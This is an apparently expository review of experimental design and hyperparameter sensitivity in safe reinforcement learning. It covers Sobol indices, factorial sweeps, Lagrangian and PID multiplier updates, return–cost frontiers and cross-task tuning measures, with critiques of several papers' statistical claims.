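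Averaging ten seeds per configuration would bring that last figure down to 0.08. A check that takes little extra work is to include a dummy setting, such as a number that the software never reads. Its total index shows how much of the other indices could be noise. The estimates also have sampling error, even when the results don't depend on a random seed. *Learning to Choose* (2026) reports negative indices for eight of the 15 inputs to a standard test function at a sample size of 25,000, although a true Sobol index can't be negative.

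Noise on a grid is harder to recognise. Pure noise on a 3 × 3 grid would, on average, give each setting a first-order share of 0.25 and the interaction a share of 0.5. The dangerous corner produces the same shares, so we can't tell from the shares alone whether the corner exists. Aung and colleagues trained each configuration of their neural networks only once, and acknowledge that the results can be noisy. They then drew 10,000 random samples from the table of results to calculate the shares. Drawing more samples makes the calculation more precise but doesn't remove noise already in the table.

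Repeated seeds solve this problem because they show how much results vary when no setting changes. With ten seeds per cell, the standard error of each average in the example would be about 1.3 points, so a corner 14 points above the rest would stand out clearly. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) uses this approach in reinforcement learning. It combines different memory architectures with different bonuses for exploring, runs ten seeds of each combination, and checks the interactions with permutation tests, which estimate how often randomly shuffled results would produce an equally strong pattern. In a condition with a penalty, every architecture scored zero without a bonus, while adding a bonus allowed them to learn, so comparing the architectures only without a bonus would have shown no difference between them.

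### When a small variance share hides a large danger

A variance share counts a dangerous region in proportion to its size. Suppose the violation rate is 18 per cent when two settings are both in the last twentieth of their ranges, and 4 per cent otherwise. This corner takes up 0.25 per cent of the whole region. A third setting lowers the rate by 3 percentage points at its low value and raises it by 3 at its high value.

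The third setting accounts for about 92 per cent of the variance. The two settings that create the danger have first-order indices of 0.004 and total indices of 0.07. Aung and colleagues label a setting non-influential if its share is below a cut-off that the user chooses. With a cut-off of 0.1, both settings would be labelled non-influential, yet 21 per cent of episodes in the worst part of the corner have a violation.

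It therefore makes sense to report the highest violation rate found anywhere in the tested region, along with the settings that produced it. However, random sampling can miss the worst settings. In this example, 256 random configurations would have a 53 per cent chance of missing the corner completely. It is also useful to test every combination of extreme values, which takes 8 configurations for three settings or 32 for five. If harm rises steadily as each setting moves in one direction, the worst case must be at one of these corners. It might be elsewhere for a setting like history length, which can cause trouble at both ends or in the middle.

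Noise also inflates the highest measured violation rate. If all 27 configurations in a grid had a true violation rate of 4 per cent, and each had 100 test episodes, the highest measured rate would typically be about 8 per cent. Rerunning the worst few configurations with new seeds gives a less biased estimate of their violation rates.

### X-MPSC

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) reports a full factorial experiment on a controller called X-MPSC. Each network in the controller's ensemble predicts how the system will move over the next few steps. Before each action, a planner changes the action as little as it can while keeping all the predicted paths within the safety limits. If the planner can't do this, the controller continues with its previous safe plan.

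Gronauer and colleagues trained controllers to swing up a simulated pendulum without breaking limits on its angle and speed. They tested ensembles of 1, 3 and 5 networks, three planning horizons and three values of a delay factor, which controls how slowly the controller's permitted region of exploration expands. They tried each combination with and without a rough physical model whose parameters were 20 per cent off. With five trials for each of the 54 configurations, there were 270 training runs.

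Results for each ensemble size were averaged over all 18 combinations of the other settings to avoid "cherry-picking", since an experimenter who fixes the other settings can choose values that make a favourite setting look good. Larger ensembles had fewer violations on average, and the physical model cut violations about tenfold. A higher delay factor reduced violations but also reward. A longer horizon sped up learning but led to more violations.

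This design uses its runs efficiently because every run contributes to an average for each of the four settings. The average for each ensemble size, for example, comes from 90 runs. A one-at-a-time experiment with five trials per configuration would have needed only 40 runs, but it would have tested each non-default value in just five of them.

Averaging discards the interactions between settings, even though the 270 runs contain them. In the main pendulum experiment, five networks combined with the physical model had no violations. More networks can't improve on zero, so the benefit of a larger ensemble may come mostly from the runs without the physical model. A table of violations by ensemble size, with and without the model, would show whether it does and would require no further training.

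Whether two settings interact depends on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose going from one network to five cuts violations from 100 to 50 without the physical model, and from 10 to 5 with it. The larger ensemble prevents 50 violations in the first case and only 5 in the second, so the settings interact when the effect is measured in number of violations. But it halves violations in both cases, so an analysis of variance on the logarithms would find no interaction. The number of violations is usually the better scale for safety, since it corresponds to the number of accidents.

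A larger ensemble is safer, but it also makes the controller more conservative and slower. Any one network can rule out an action, so a single inaccurate network can block safe ones. In the glucose controller, by contrast, disagreement among critics can make the controller more likely to choose a dose. Computing time rises from 89 milliseconds per decision with one network to 872 with five, while a robot that acts 50 times a second has only 20 milliseconds for each decision. Gronauer and colleagues varied the ensemble size only on the pendulum and used five networks on their other three tasks, so there is no evidence about whether the safety benefit extends to other tasks.

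### FESSNC

*FESSNC* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports a grid experiment whose individual results are less reassuring than the overall picture. The controller steers a simulated vehicle to a target inside a circular wall with a radius of 2, while random disturbances push the vehicle around. The experiment varied three settings: k, which sets how quickly the vehicle should approach the target, and the weights λ₁ and λ₂ on stability and safety during training. Each setting took the values 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0, and the experiment tested all 27 controllers on ten trajectories.

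The paper concludes that the method is "not very sensitive" to these settings. But the error, the vehicle's closest distance to the target, ranges from 0.0004 to 0.11, a factor of 275. Whether this matters depends on how much precision the task requires. The paper elsewhere defines success as staying within 0.1 of the target for two seconds. Of the 27 controllers, 26 get that close, so the conclusion is mostly fair by that standard, but it would be badly wrong for a task that needed a precision of 0.005.

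The grid also appears to contain a strong interaction that the paper doesn't discuss. The table below averages the published errors over the three values of λ₂.

| Stability weight λ₁ | k = 0.1 | k = 0.5 | k = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.070 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 0.040 |
| 1.0 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.040 |
| Average | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.036 |

Raising k reduces the error when λ₁ is 0.1 and greatly increases it when λ₁ is 0.5. The averages in the bottom row barely change with k, so from them alone k would seem hardly to matter. Averaging over the other settings, as in the X-MPSC experiment, prevents an experimenter from choosing favourable values but can hide an effect whose direction depends on those settings.

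The variance of the 27 errors doesn't show whether their differences are more than seed noise. The three settings individually account for 24 per cent of the variance and their interactions for 76 per cent, while pure noise on a grid of this size would on average give 23 and 77 per cent. The smallest errors are better evidence that the settings matter. The three lowest, 0.0004, 0.0008 and 0.002, all come from controllers with k = 0.1 and λ₁ = 0.5, and every other error is at least 0.01. If the settings had no influence, the three lowest errors would share the same values of two settings less than 1 per cent of the time. The variance calculation doesn't reveal this pattern because the differences among the large errors are much greater.

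The safety results have a different problem, an unexplained outlier in one of the 27 cells. In the other 26, the vehicle's greatest distance from the target was between 1.66 and 1.95, just inside the wall. A final step in the method corrects the trained controller so that it should stay within the safe region, which may explain why the training weights had so little effect on safety. In the remaining cell, where all three settings are 0.5, the published distance is 11.77. This could be a misprint for 1.77, since the standard deviation in the same cell is only 0.04. The paper doesn't comment on it, though reporting the maximum over the grid would have forced someone to check. If the figure is correct, the controller at the centre of the grid drove the vehicle far beyond the wall.

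### A Sobol analysis of a chemical plant

*A Plantwide Simulation Library for Control-Oriented Design* (Territo, Briceno-Mena and Romagnoli, 2026) applies Sobol indices to a simulated chemical plant. The plant's controllers are conventional feedback rules with no learning, so running thousands of simulations is practical. The results show how strong interactions can be in a control problem.

The study varied five design variables, with a sample size of 256, and recorded whether the plant kept a steady operating point after a 10 per cent increase in production. It also calculated the damping ratio, a standard measure of how quickly small oscillations die away, which engineers can work out without running a simulation. The table gives the total index of each variable for both outcomes.

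| Design variable | Damping ratio | Actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in the composition measurement | 0.480 | 0.736 |
| Share of reactor heat reused elsewhere | 0.244 | 0.584 |
| Strength of the temperature controller's response | 0.599 | 0.330 |
| Integral time of the temperature controller | 0.025 | 0.305 |
| Column pressure | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The measurement delay has a first-order index of only 0.203 for the actual outcome, so most of its influence comes through interactions. The total indices for that outcome add up to nearly 2, whereas they would add up to 1 without interactions. One-at-a-time sweeps on this plant would give results that depended heavily on the chosen defaults. The estimates are rough, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.158 to 0.504 for the integral time.

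The integral time, which sets how quickly the controller reacts to accumulated error, hardly affects the damping ratio but considerably affects whether the plant stays steady. Researchers who ran a thorough global analysis of the damping ratio alone would have dismissed the integral time as unimportant. For a learned controller, Sobol indices of the return alone could likewise make an important setting look unimportant.

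In a separate experiment, Territo and colleagues combined factorial and random designs. They crossed seven plant designs with six disturbances and ran each pair with 48 semi-random choices of controller tuning and measurement delay. Of the 2,016 runs, 82 (4.1 per cent) ended in sustained oscillation. One plant design accounted for 53 of these and one disturbance, a 20 per cent increase in production, accounted for 50, so at least 21 involved both. At least 21 of that pair's 48 runs therefore oscillated, or about 44 per cent, which is more than ten times the overall rate.

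## Mapping the trade-off between task performance and safety

A joint experiment may show that a cost limit has a large effect, but this is expected because a preference setting is meant to change the controller's behavior. Someone choosing its value needs to know how much performance they would lose for each reduction in harm. The clearest way to show this is to plot return against cost, with one labeled point for each value of the setting.

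Separate curves for return and cost contain the same numbers, but they make it hard to compare controllers whose settings have different units. We can compare the returns and costs that result from a cost limit of 25 and a multiplier of 2, but not the settings themselves. The setting labels matter because a smooth-looking curve can hide a place where a small change in the setting greatly changes the results. If multipliers of 0.8 and 1.1 give almost the same point and 0.7 gives one far away, only the labels show how close together those settings are.

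### The Pareto frontier and its slope

Suppose a designer has four controllers. A has a cost of 10 and a return of 50, B has 50 and 60, C has 100 and 100, and D has 60 and 55. Nobody should choose D, since B has a higher return and a lower cost. The other three form the Pareto frontier, the set of controllers for which no alternative is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

The slope of the frontier is the return gained per extra unit of cost, so it shows how much return would be lost by tightening the limit. Going from C to B gives up 40 units of return to avoid 50 units of cost, or 0.8 per unit. Going from B to A gives up only 0.25 per unit. An operator who stopped at B because the first step gave up so much return would miss a further reduction in cost that gives up less return per unit.

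A frontier drawn from experiments depends on the training method as well as the task. Yu and colleagues tested controllers on HASARD, a benchmark in which the controller works from first-person images. On the easiest level of one task, PPO with no cost limit earned a reward of 9.68 with a cost of 109.30, while their own method earned 19.46 with a cost of 12.80. From PPO's results alone, one might have assumed that reducing the cost would also reduce the reward.

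### How a multiplier selects a controller

The usual way to train for a cost limit d is to combine return R and cost C in one objective, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ[C(π) − d].

Training adjusts the policy π to maximise L and adjusts λ, which can't be negative, to minimise it. If λ is fixed, λd is the same for every policy, so training maximises R − λC. The hand-set risk penalty in the glucose controller works in much the same way.

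On a smooth frontier that gets steadily flatter as cost rises, the policy with the highest score is the one where the slope equals λ. The frontier of A, B and C gets steeper instead, and B doesn't score highest at any λ, although it is the best single controller for a cost limit of 50. With λ = 0.5, A, B and C score 45, 35 and 50, so C is highest. With λ = 0.6, they score 44, 30 and 40, so A is highest. Raising λ slightly past about 0.56 therefore moves the cost from 100 to 10.

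In theory, the designer can get around this by mixing policies. Using C in four of every nine episodes and A in the rest gives an average cost of 50 and an average return of 72, which is better than B on these averages. But four-ninths of the episodes then have a cost of 100. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the operator cares about average cost, which is not the case for many kinds of harm.

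### Two ways to update the multiplier

The simplest way to find a suitable λ during training is the gradient update:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(Cₖ − d)),

where η is a step size and Cₖ is the latest average cost. With η = 0.035, a limit of 25 and a cost of 35, each update adds 0.35. Ten such updates add 3.5. If cost then falls to 20, each update subtracts only 0.175, so it takes 20 updates to undo the increase, and during that time the controller is more cautious than it needs to be. This lag is one source of oscillation.

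The PID update borrows its form from the classical feedback rule:

λₖ₊₁ = max(0, K_P ξₖ + K_I Iₖ + K_D ∂ₖ).

Here ξₖ = Cₖ − d is the current excess, Iₖ is the accumulated excess, which can't go below zero, and ∂ₖ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. The K's are gains that someone has to choose. Suppose they are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, the current excess is 10, the accumulated excess is 50 and cost has just risen by 4. Then λ is 1 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.9. If cost next drops to 5 below the limit, the formula gives −0.05 and λ is set to zero, whereas a gradient update would have lowered it only slightly.

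L is linear in λ when the policy is fixed, so setting λ to its best value at every step, instead of adjusting it gradually, makes it switch abruptly between zero and its maximum. With a cost limit of 25 and a maximum λ of 10, an average cost of 24.9 gives λ = 0 and an average cost of 25.1 gives λ = 10. λ never takes the moderate values that most limits need.

Yu and colleagues replace this switch with a gradual response. They add a term, λ²/2β, that makes large multipliers expensive, and they count cost twice, once as a plain average and once as an average that gives more weight to episodes with a high penalised return. If every episode has the same cost c, the two averages are equal and the multiplier is

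λ = β(2c − d),

within its permitted range. With their default β of 0.1 and a limit of 25, a cost of 20 gives λ = 1.5 and a cost of 30 gives 3.5. The penalty starts at a cost of 12.5, well before the controller reaches the limit.

On a simulated running task with the four-legged Ant robot, average cost exceeded the limit in 6.7 per cent of logged training updates, compared with 38.7 per cent for PPO with the ordinary Lagrangian method. The multiplier moved more than ten times as much per update, so the benefit didn't come from keeping it steady. Early activation can also leave much of the permitted cost unused. On the hardest level of the HASARD task above, for example, the controller's average cost was 2.85 against a limit of 50.

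### Eight tasks and 2,480 training runs

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) drew return–cost frontiers for eight simulated robot tasks. Four are navigation tasks with hazards or forbidden areas, and four reward a robot for moving fast but assign a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. For each task, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10. They also trained three methods at each of two cost limits: updating the multiplier by gradient, updating it by PID control, and fixing it at the value chosen from the frontier for that limit. With ten seeds per configuration, the experiments took 2,480 runs and about 57,000 processor-core hours.

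In SafetyPointGoal1, a navigation task, a small robot drives past hazards to a series of goals. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the last 5 per cent of training.

| Cost limit | Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Fixed multiplier, 4.67 | 5.80 ± 2.77 | 8.49 ± 4.84 |
| 10 | Gradient updates | 6.62 ± 3.12 | 9.06 ± 2.46 |
| 10 | PID updates | 22.34 ± 1.64 | 27.47 ± 2.13 |
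| 25 | Fixed multiplier, 2.31 | 23.80 ± 0.92 | 25.48 ± 1.82 |
| 25 | Gradient updates | 22.83 ± 1.85 | 25.52 ± 0.56 |
| 25 | PID updates | 24.73 ± 0.70 | 30.84 ± 1.98 |

With gradient updates, tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced both cost and return by about 16, or roughly one unit of return per unit of cost. The frontier is much flatter at higher costs. The PID controller, with a cost of 30.84, had a return only 0.93 higher than the fixed-multiplier controller, with a cost of 25.48, a difference of about 0.17 per unit of cost. On this task, reducing cost from 31 to 25 therefore barely lowers return, while reducing it from 25 to 9 lowers return by about 70 per cent.

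The PID controller trained with a limit of 10 had a higher cost and a lower return than the gradient controller trained with a limit of 25. Since a lower limit does not always mean a safer controller, it is better to plot measured cost on the axis and use the limit only as a label.

The PID gains are the likely cause. Spoor and colleagues set K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and K_D to zero, and λ started at 1. For λ to reach 4.67, the fixed multiplier that suited a limit of 10, the accumulated excess cost would have to grow to about 36,700. If λ changes once per batch of 20,000 steps, a run has 1,750 updates, so cost would have to average about 21 over the limit for the whole run. It was still 17 over at the end, so λ was still rising when training stopped. The experiment is good evidence against these gains, but not against PID updates in general.

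At a limit of 25, all three methods exceeded the limit on average, two of them by only about 0.5. For the fixed multiplier, that excess is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. At a limit of 10, the gradient controller complied on average, with a cost of 9.06, but if costs vary between seeds roughly as a normal distribution, about a third of its training runs would exceed the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. These figures suggest that they should, or at least that they should test each trained controller before using it.

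### The winner depends on the limit

In the next table, the stricter limit is 10 for the navigation tasks (the first four) and 25 for the speed tasks. The looser limit is 25 or 400. The best method is the one with the highest return among those whose average cost stayed within the limit.

| Task | Fixed multiplier for a limit of 25 | Best at the stricter limit | Best at the looser limit | Recommended limits |
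|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | Fixed | PID | 20, 150 |
| Goal | 2.31 | Gradient | None | 15, 40 |
| Button | 4.33 | Gradient | PID | 50, 150 |
| Push | 0.73 | Gradient | PID | 10, 50 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | Gradient | PID | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | Gradient | Gradient | 5, 400 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | PID | Fixed | 5, 400 |
| Ant | 1.28 | PID | Gradient | 5, 400 |

On six tasks, a different method performs best at each limit. Spoor and colleagues conclude that a comparison at one limit can't establish which method is better. They recommend testing each task at one limit where the frontier is steep and at least one where it is flatter. None of their recommended limits is 25, the usual benchmark value.

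The advice is sound, though some of the changes in which method performs best are probably noise. On Hopper at the looser limit, PID beat gradient updates by 31 units of return, but each had a standard deviation of around 150. On Push at the looser limit, PID led by only 1.1, with standard deviations of between 2 and 3. The methods differ more clearly in how often they comply. Gradient updates kept average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases and never exceeded it by more than 2.75. The other two methods complied in nine cases each, and some of their violations were much larger.

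The recommended limits, like other benchmark limits, are for comparing algorithms, not for deciding how much harm is acceptable. But a warehouse that has already decided how much harm it would tolerate can use the frontier to check whether a somewhat stricter limit would reduce task performance.

A fixed multiplier has to be chosen for the particular task and limit. The suggested values for a limit of 25 differ by a factor of six between tasks, and across all limits they range from 0.07 to 7.95. The lowest value, 0.07 for Hopper at a limit of 400, is below the lowest multiplier in the sweep, so the sweep should have gone lower for that task.

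Even the suggested multiplier can produce a cost far from the limit. On Circle, with a limit of 25, it gave a cost of 4.75. Spoor and colleagues attribute such misses to the smoothing they applied when drawing the frontier. Smoothing distorts the frontier most where cost changes abruptly with the multiplier, because it replaces the abrupt change with a gradual one and places the limit somewhere along it.

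Hopper's frontier has the same shape as the A, B and C example. It is steep below a cost of about 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. In theory, no fixed multiplier should settle in the flatter part, so points there may be averages of some seeds with low cost and others with high cost. The fixed multiplier for a limit of 400 gave costs with a standard deviation of 199 between seeds, which is consistent with this. Plotting each seed separately would show whether the points are such averages.

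Part of the multiplier's sensitivity may come from the training software. Spoor and colleagues rescale two gradients, the directions in which to change the policy to raise return and to raise cost, so that they balance when λ is 1. At a point on a smooth frontier the gradients point the same way, so after rescaling they cancel only if λ is exactly 1. With perfect gradients, a fixed λ of 0.9 would keep pushing the controller towards more return and more cost, and 1.1 towards less of both. The suggested multipliers are widely spread, so noise in real gradients must soften this effect, but a sweep without the rescaling might produce a gentler curve.

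The frontiers are also specific to PPO. In a preliminary test on Circle with five seeds, soft actor-critic's frontier had a different shape and was less favourable.

### One safety bias for seven tasks

*SB-TRPO* replaces the multiplier with a safety bias, β (unrelated to the β in Yu and colleagues' formula). Before each small policy update, the algorithm estimates the largest cost reduction the update could achieve and requires a fraction β of it. It uses any remaining freedom in choosing the update to raise return. For example, if the largest possible reduction is 8 and β is 0.75, the update must cut cost by about 6.

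The experiments used 0.75 on all seven tasks, which the paper presents as evidence of robustness. That value gave good results compared with rival methods on every task, so a designer may not need to search for a new one each time. But the setting still matters, because values from 0.6 to 0.9 move the controller along the nearly straight frontier mentioned earlier, with more safety at higher values.

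The same value of β can also give different levels of safety on different tasks. At 0.75, a simulated car avoided violations in 99 per cent of episodes when driving in circles, but in 66 per cent when driving to goals. An operator who could accept violations in one episode out of ten would find the controller stricter than necessary for driving in circles and unusable for driving to goals.

In a further experiment, a small change in β had a large effect. The main version of the method doesn't use a critic. A version with a critic, also run at β = 0.75, completed only 40 per cent of car-to-goal episodes without a violation. Raising β to 0.8 increased this to 62 per cent but cut the safe reward from 5.9 to 2.3. The paper fairly describes this as a simple adjustment, but someone who relied on the robustness claim and kept β at 0.75 would have had violations in 60 per cent of episodes.

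*SB-TRPO* also compares cost limits of 0 and 15 for four rival algorithms, and argues that tuning the limit makes controllers less safe for little extra reward. Results on a swimming task strongly support this for constrained policy optimisation (CPO), an older method that tries to stay within the limit at every update. Raising the limit from 0 to 15 cut CPO's share of violation-free episodes from 99 to 0.1 per cent, and its safe reward was close to zero at both limits. On the car-circling task, however, CPO with a limit of 0 was safe mostly because it did very little. Raising the limit to 15 increased its safe reward from 0.96 to 8.3, while violation-free episodes fell from 99 to 54 per cent.

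### A cap that was too low

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, found that the maximum value set for the multiplier can determine whether a controller is safe. Their method, O3SRL, learns from recorded data without trying actions itself. It has a short list of candidate multipliers between zero and the maximum. Every few training steps, it draws one at random and uses it to combine reward and cost. It gradually adjusts the odds of drawing each candidate according to how the candidates perform.

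One experiment compared caps of 2, 5 and 10 on eight simulated robot tasks with a strict cost limit of 5, using three seeds for each cap. With a cap of 2, average cost exceeded the limit on five tasks, reaching 13 times the limit on the worst, in which a drone flies in circles. With caps of 5 and 10, average cost stayed within the limit on all eight tasks.

If enforcing a limit requires a multiplier of 3 and the cap is 2, the penalty for unsafe behaviour is too weak however well the algorithm picks from its list. The cap therefore has to exceed the required multiplier, which nobody knows beforehand. But setting the cap too high can also lower reward. On the drone-circling task, normalised reward fell from 0.49 with a cap of 5 to 0.37 with a cap of 10.

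The averages also hide seeds that exceeded the limit. On another drone task, with a cap of 5, cost relative to the limit was 0.68 ± 1.18 across three seeds. Because costs can't be negative, a standard deviation that large relative to the average means that two seeds had costs of practically zero, so the third must have had a cost of about twice the limit. The same calculation for a cap of 10 puts one seed about 14 per cent over the limit.

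Chemingui and colleagues also trained with five fixed multipliers on the drone-circling task. From the weakest multiplier to the strongest, costs were about 91, 83, 12, 0 and 0, and rewards were 0.90, 0.86, 0.55, 0.47 and 0.39. Cost drops sharply between the second value and the third, and the fifth lowers reward without any further gain in safety. O3SRL had a reward of 0.49 and a cost of about 1, little different from the fourth fixed value. Its advantage is that the designer doesn't have to know which of the five to use, which matters a great deal when there is no safe way to try them all. Calibration rules that pick a multiplier from held-out data address the same difficulty.

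### A limit that hardly affected reward

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*, trained a simulated car to join a busy highway from a slip road. A shield replaces manoeuvres that would probably cause a collision. They tried cost limits of 0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001, with five seeds each. The limit strongly affected average cost but changed average reward only slightly. Large limits made training unstable and cost much higher, and the smallest limit slowed learning. A limit of 0.01 gave the best average cost and reward.

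If 0.01 gives both the lowest cost and the highest reward, the other three limits aren't on the frontier. The limit is then acting less like a preference between safety and performance and more like an ordinary training setting with a best value. Training the 0.001 controller for longer would show whether its higher cost is a lasting effect of the limit or just slow learning.

This result undermines another part of the design. The system is meant to suit each user by calculating a cost limit between 0 and 0.1 from the user's appetite for risk and the traffic density. In the paper's worked example, a user with a moderate appetite for risk in fairly light traffic gets a limit of 0.0595, about six times the value that did best in the sweep. Even a bold driver has no reason to want a looser limit if reward barely changes, because the added risk would not bring a benefit such as a quicker merge.

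### Do automatic updates remove the need for tuning?

Someone could object that this mapping is unnecessary, because an algorithm that adjusts λ by itself needs only a cost limit, which people can understand and debate. This objection has considerable merit. The best fixed multiplier varied by a factor of more than 100 across Spoor and colleagues' tasks and limits, while gradient updates with the same step size and starting value came close to the limit or stayed under it every time. For a new task with an agreed limit, gradient updates are a much better starting point than a multiplier chosen by hand.

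But automatic updates have settings of their own. A gradient update needs a step size and a starting value, a PID update needs three gains, and O3SRL needs a cap and a list of candidates. *SB-TRPO* lists PID gains of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1 for one of the methods it compares against. That K_P is 1,000 times the one Spoor and colleagues used, and the K_I is 100 times theirs. Two papers reporting results for "PID" may therefore describe controllers that respond to danger at very different speeds.

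The multiplier's starting value matters most when the cost limit is zero. Cost can't be negative, so it never falls below the limit and, as *SB-TRPO* points out, gradient updates can only raise the multiplier. If the multiplier starts too high, the controller stays too cautious for the rest of training.

Yu and colleagues' method removes the step size but adds β, a second smoothing setting and a maximum multiplier. They prove that it finds the best policy within the limit if β has one particular value, but calculating that value requires the optimal multiplier, which the method is supposed to find. For other values, they prove bounds on excess cost and lost reward. A larger β tightens the cost bound and loosens the reward bound, so in theory β partly controls how cautious the policy is.

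In practice, β seems to need little tuning. Final average cost stayed under 25 and reward varied by less than 4 per cent across the tested values of β from 0.1 upwards, including a version without the λ² term. An added setting can be harmless, as β was in that sweep, or it can determine whether the controller is safe, as O3SRL's cap did, and the only way to find out which is to test different values.

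The gradient step size of 0.035 is also worth testing this way. Spoor and colleagues use it, *SB-TRPO* lists it for three rival methods, and the racing controller's update rule includes it. Neither Spoor and colleagues nor *SB-TRPO* reports results for other values. Training with step sizes from 0.0035 to 0.35, at one strict and one loose cost limit, would show whether the good record of gradient updates depends on this shared value.

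## Tuning studies across many tasks

Gradient updates with a step size of 0.035 kept average cost close to or under the limit on eight robot tasks. The independence ratio in RE-SAC, by contrast, had to be near 1 for one running robot and near 0 for another. A designer who wants to use one controller for many patients or warehouses needs to know whether a setting works across tasks, like the step size, or needs different values for different tasks, like the ratio. Finding out requires training the same configurations on many tasks.

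### Measuring what tuning for each task is worth

Jacob Adkins, Michael Bowling and Adam White propose a measure for this in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*. Sensitivity is the average score when someone tunes the controller separately for each task, minus the best average score that any single configuration achieves:

Φ = average over tasks of [max over h of s(e, h)] − max over h of [average over tasks of s(e, h)],

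where s(e, h) is the score of configuration h on task e. Returns on different tasks have different scales, so the scores are rescaled returns. On each task, 0 is the 5th percentile of all the results and 1 is the 95th.

Here is an invented example with two configurations and two tasks.

| Configuration | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
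| Best for each task | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.95. The best fixed choice is B, with 0.75, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

A low sensitivity means one configuration can serve all the tasks, but that configuration may still be hard to find, and small changes to it may sharply reduce performance. If a history of eight steps scored 1.0 on every task and histories of seven and nine steps scored 0, the sensitivity would be zero, even though the controller would need extremely fine tuning.

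A second measure, effective hyperparameter dimensionality, is the smallest number of settings that someone has to tune for each task to reach 95 per cent of the fully tuned score. The other settings stay at their values in the best fixed configuration. Suppose a controller has four settings, a fully tuned score of 0.95 and a best fixed score of 0.75. The target is then about 0.90. If tuning only the history length for each task gives 0.85, and tuning both the history length and the number of critics gives 0.91, the dimensionality is 2. Two controllers with the same sensitivity can differ a lot in dimensionality, and a controller with a dimensionality of 1 is much less work to set up.

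### Four million runs of PPO

In the experiment that introduced these measures, Adkins and colleagues trained PPO and six variants on five simulated robots. They tried five values for each of four settings, giving 625 configurations per algorithm, and ran each configuration 200 times on every robot, for over 4.3 million training runs. They scored runs by average return over the whole of training.

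Each of the six variants rescales some quantity inside PPO, such as its observations or its estimates of how much better one action is than another. Earlier work had claimed that several of these changes make tuning easier. None of the variants both raised the tuned score and lowered the sensitivity. The three that rescale the action estimates all raised the tuned score but also made PPO more sensitive.

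For two of those three variants, sensitivity rose by more than the tuned score did. Since the best fixed score equals the tuned score minus the sensitivity, their best fixed configurations must have done worse than plain PPO's. An engineer who tunes for each robot would benefit from these variants, but one who needs a single configuration for all five robots would do better with plain PPO, which a comparison of tuned scores alone would not show.

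The setting most worth tuning also depended on the variant. Plain PPO benefited most from tuning the return-mixing parameter, which controls how far training relies on actual rewards before switching to the critic's estimate. The critic's step size mattered most for the two variants that did worse at fixed settings.

Adkins and colleagues point out that these results depend on the choice of tasks, and someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by including easy ones. If the example above had two more tasks on which A and B both scored 1.0, the sensitivity would fall from 0.20 to 0.10. They repeated the analysis with each robot left out in turn, and the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO. This is only partly reassuring because the five robots are fairly similar.

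They also warn that the grid's spacing and the rescaling method affect the results. The grid's edges may matter as well. For plain PPO, the paper lists what appear to be the best configurations for each robot. On three of the five robots, the return-mixing parameter is 0.9, the highest value in the grid, although designers often use 0.95.

Noise also inflates the measured sensitivity, particularly for anyone who copies the method with fewer runs. The tuned score takes a separate maximum on each task, so lucky results raise it more than they raise the fixed score. Suppose all 625 configurations were equally good on five tasks, and scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true sensitivity would be zero, but the measured sensitivity would be about 0.01 with 200 runs per configuration and about 0.08 with five runs.

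### Failed runs that disappear from the results

Training diverged, or broke down, for some configurations near the edges of the grid. Adkins and colleagues dropped any configuration that diverged in more than 10 per cent of its runs, and averaged the rest over the runs that did not diverge. This is a reasonable way to study average return, because a configuration that often breaks down is unlikely to be the best one, but it could be disastrous for studying safety.

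Suppose configuration C has an average cost of 22 in each of its 200 runs. Configuration D has a cost of 20 in 181 runs, but in the other 19 training breaks down and the cost is 500. D's failure rate is 9.5 per cent, so it stays in the analysis. Its average cost is 20 if the failed runs are excluded, which makes it look safer than C, but about 66 if they are included.

Dropping a configuration completely is no better, because the plot then doesn't show where runs start to fail. Without the failed runs at two critics, for example, RE-SAC's curves would not show that small ensembles can fail. *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies* (2024) makes the same point about statistical simulations in general, where leaving out conditions with many failures can conceal how badly a method performs. Experimenters who measure safety should count each failed run as a failure,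 assign it the worst cost the task allows if the real cost is unknown, and report the number of failed runs for every configuration.

### Which settings matter depends on the data

*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) covered far more tasks, but with far fewer runs on each. The team trained 162,864 controllers with ten algorithms on 114 datasets of recorded behaviour, including robot movement, mazes and Atari games. A full search tried about 200 configurations of one algorithm on one dataset.

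For each algorithm and dataset, the researchers compared how much scores varied between configurations with how much they varied between seeds. Scores varied more between configurations in 92 per cent of cases, or 83 per cent with outlying configurations removed. An experimenter with a fixed budget would therefore often learn more from trying more configurations than from running a few of them with many seeds.

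The search ranges were wide and included many poor values, so this result doesn't mean that 92 per cent of controllers need fine tuning. Among the best quarter of configurations, scores varied about as much as they did between seeds. This is limited evidence for a broad plateau of good values, because picking the top quarter of any bell-shaped set of scores roughly halves the standard deviation, whether or not the chosen configurations are close together.

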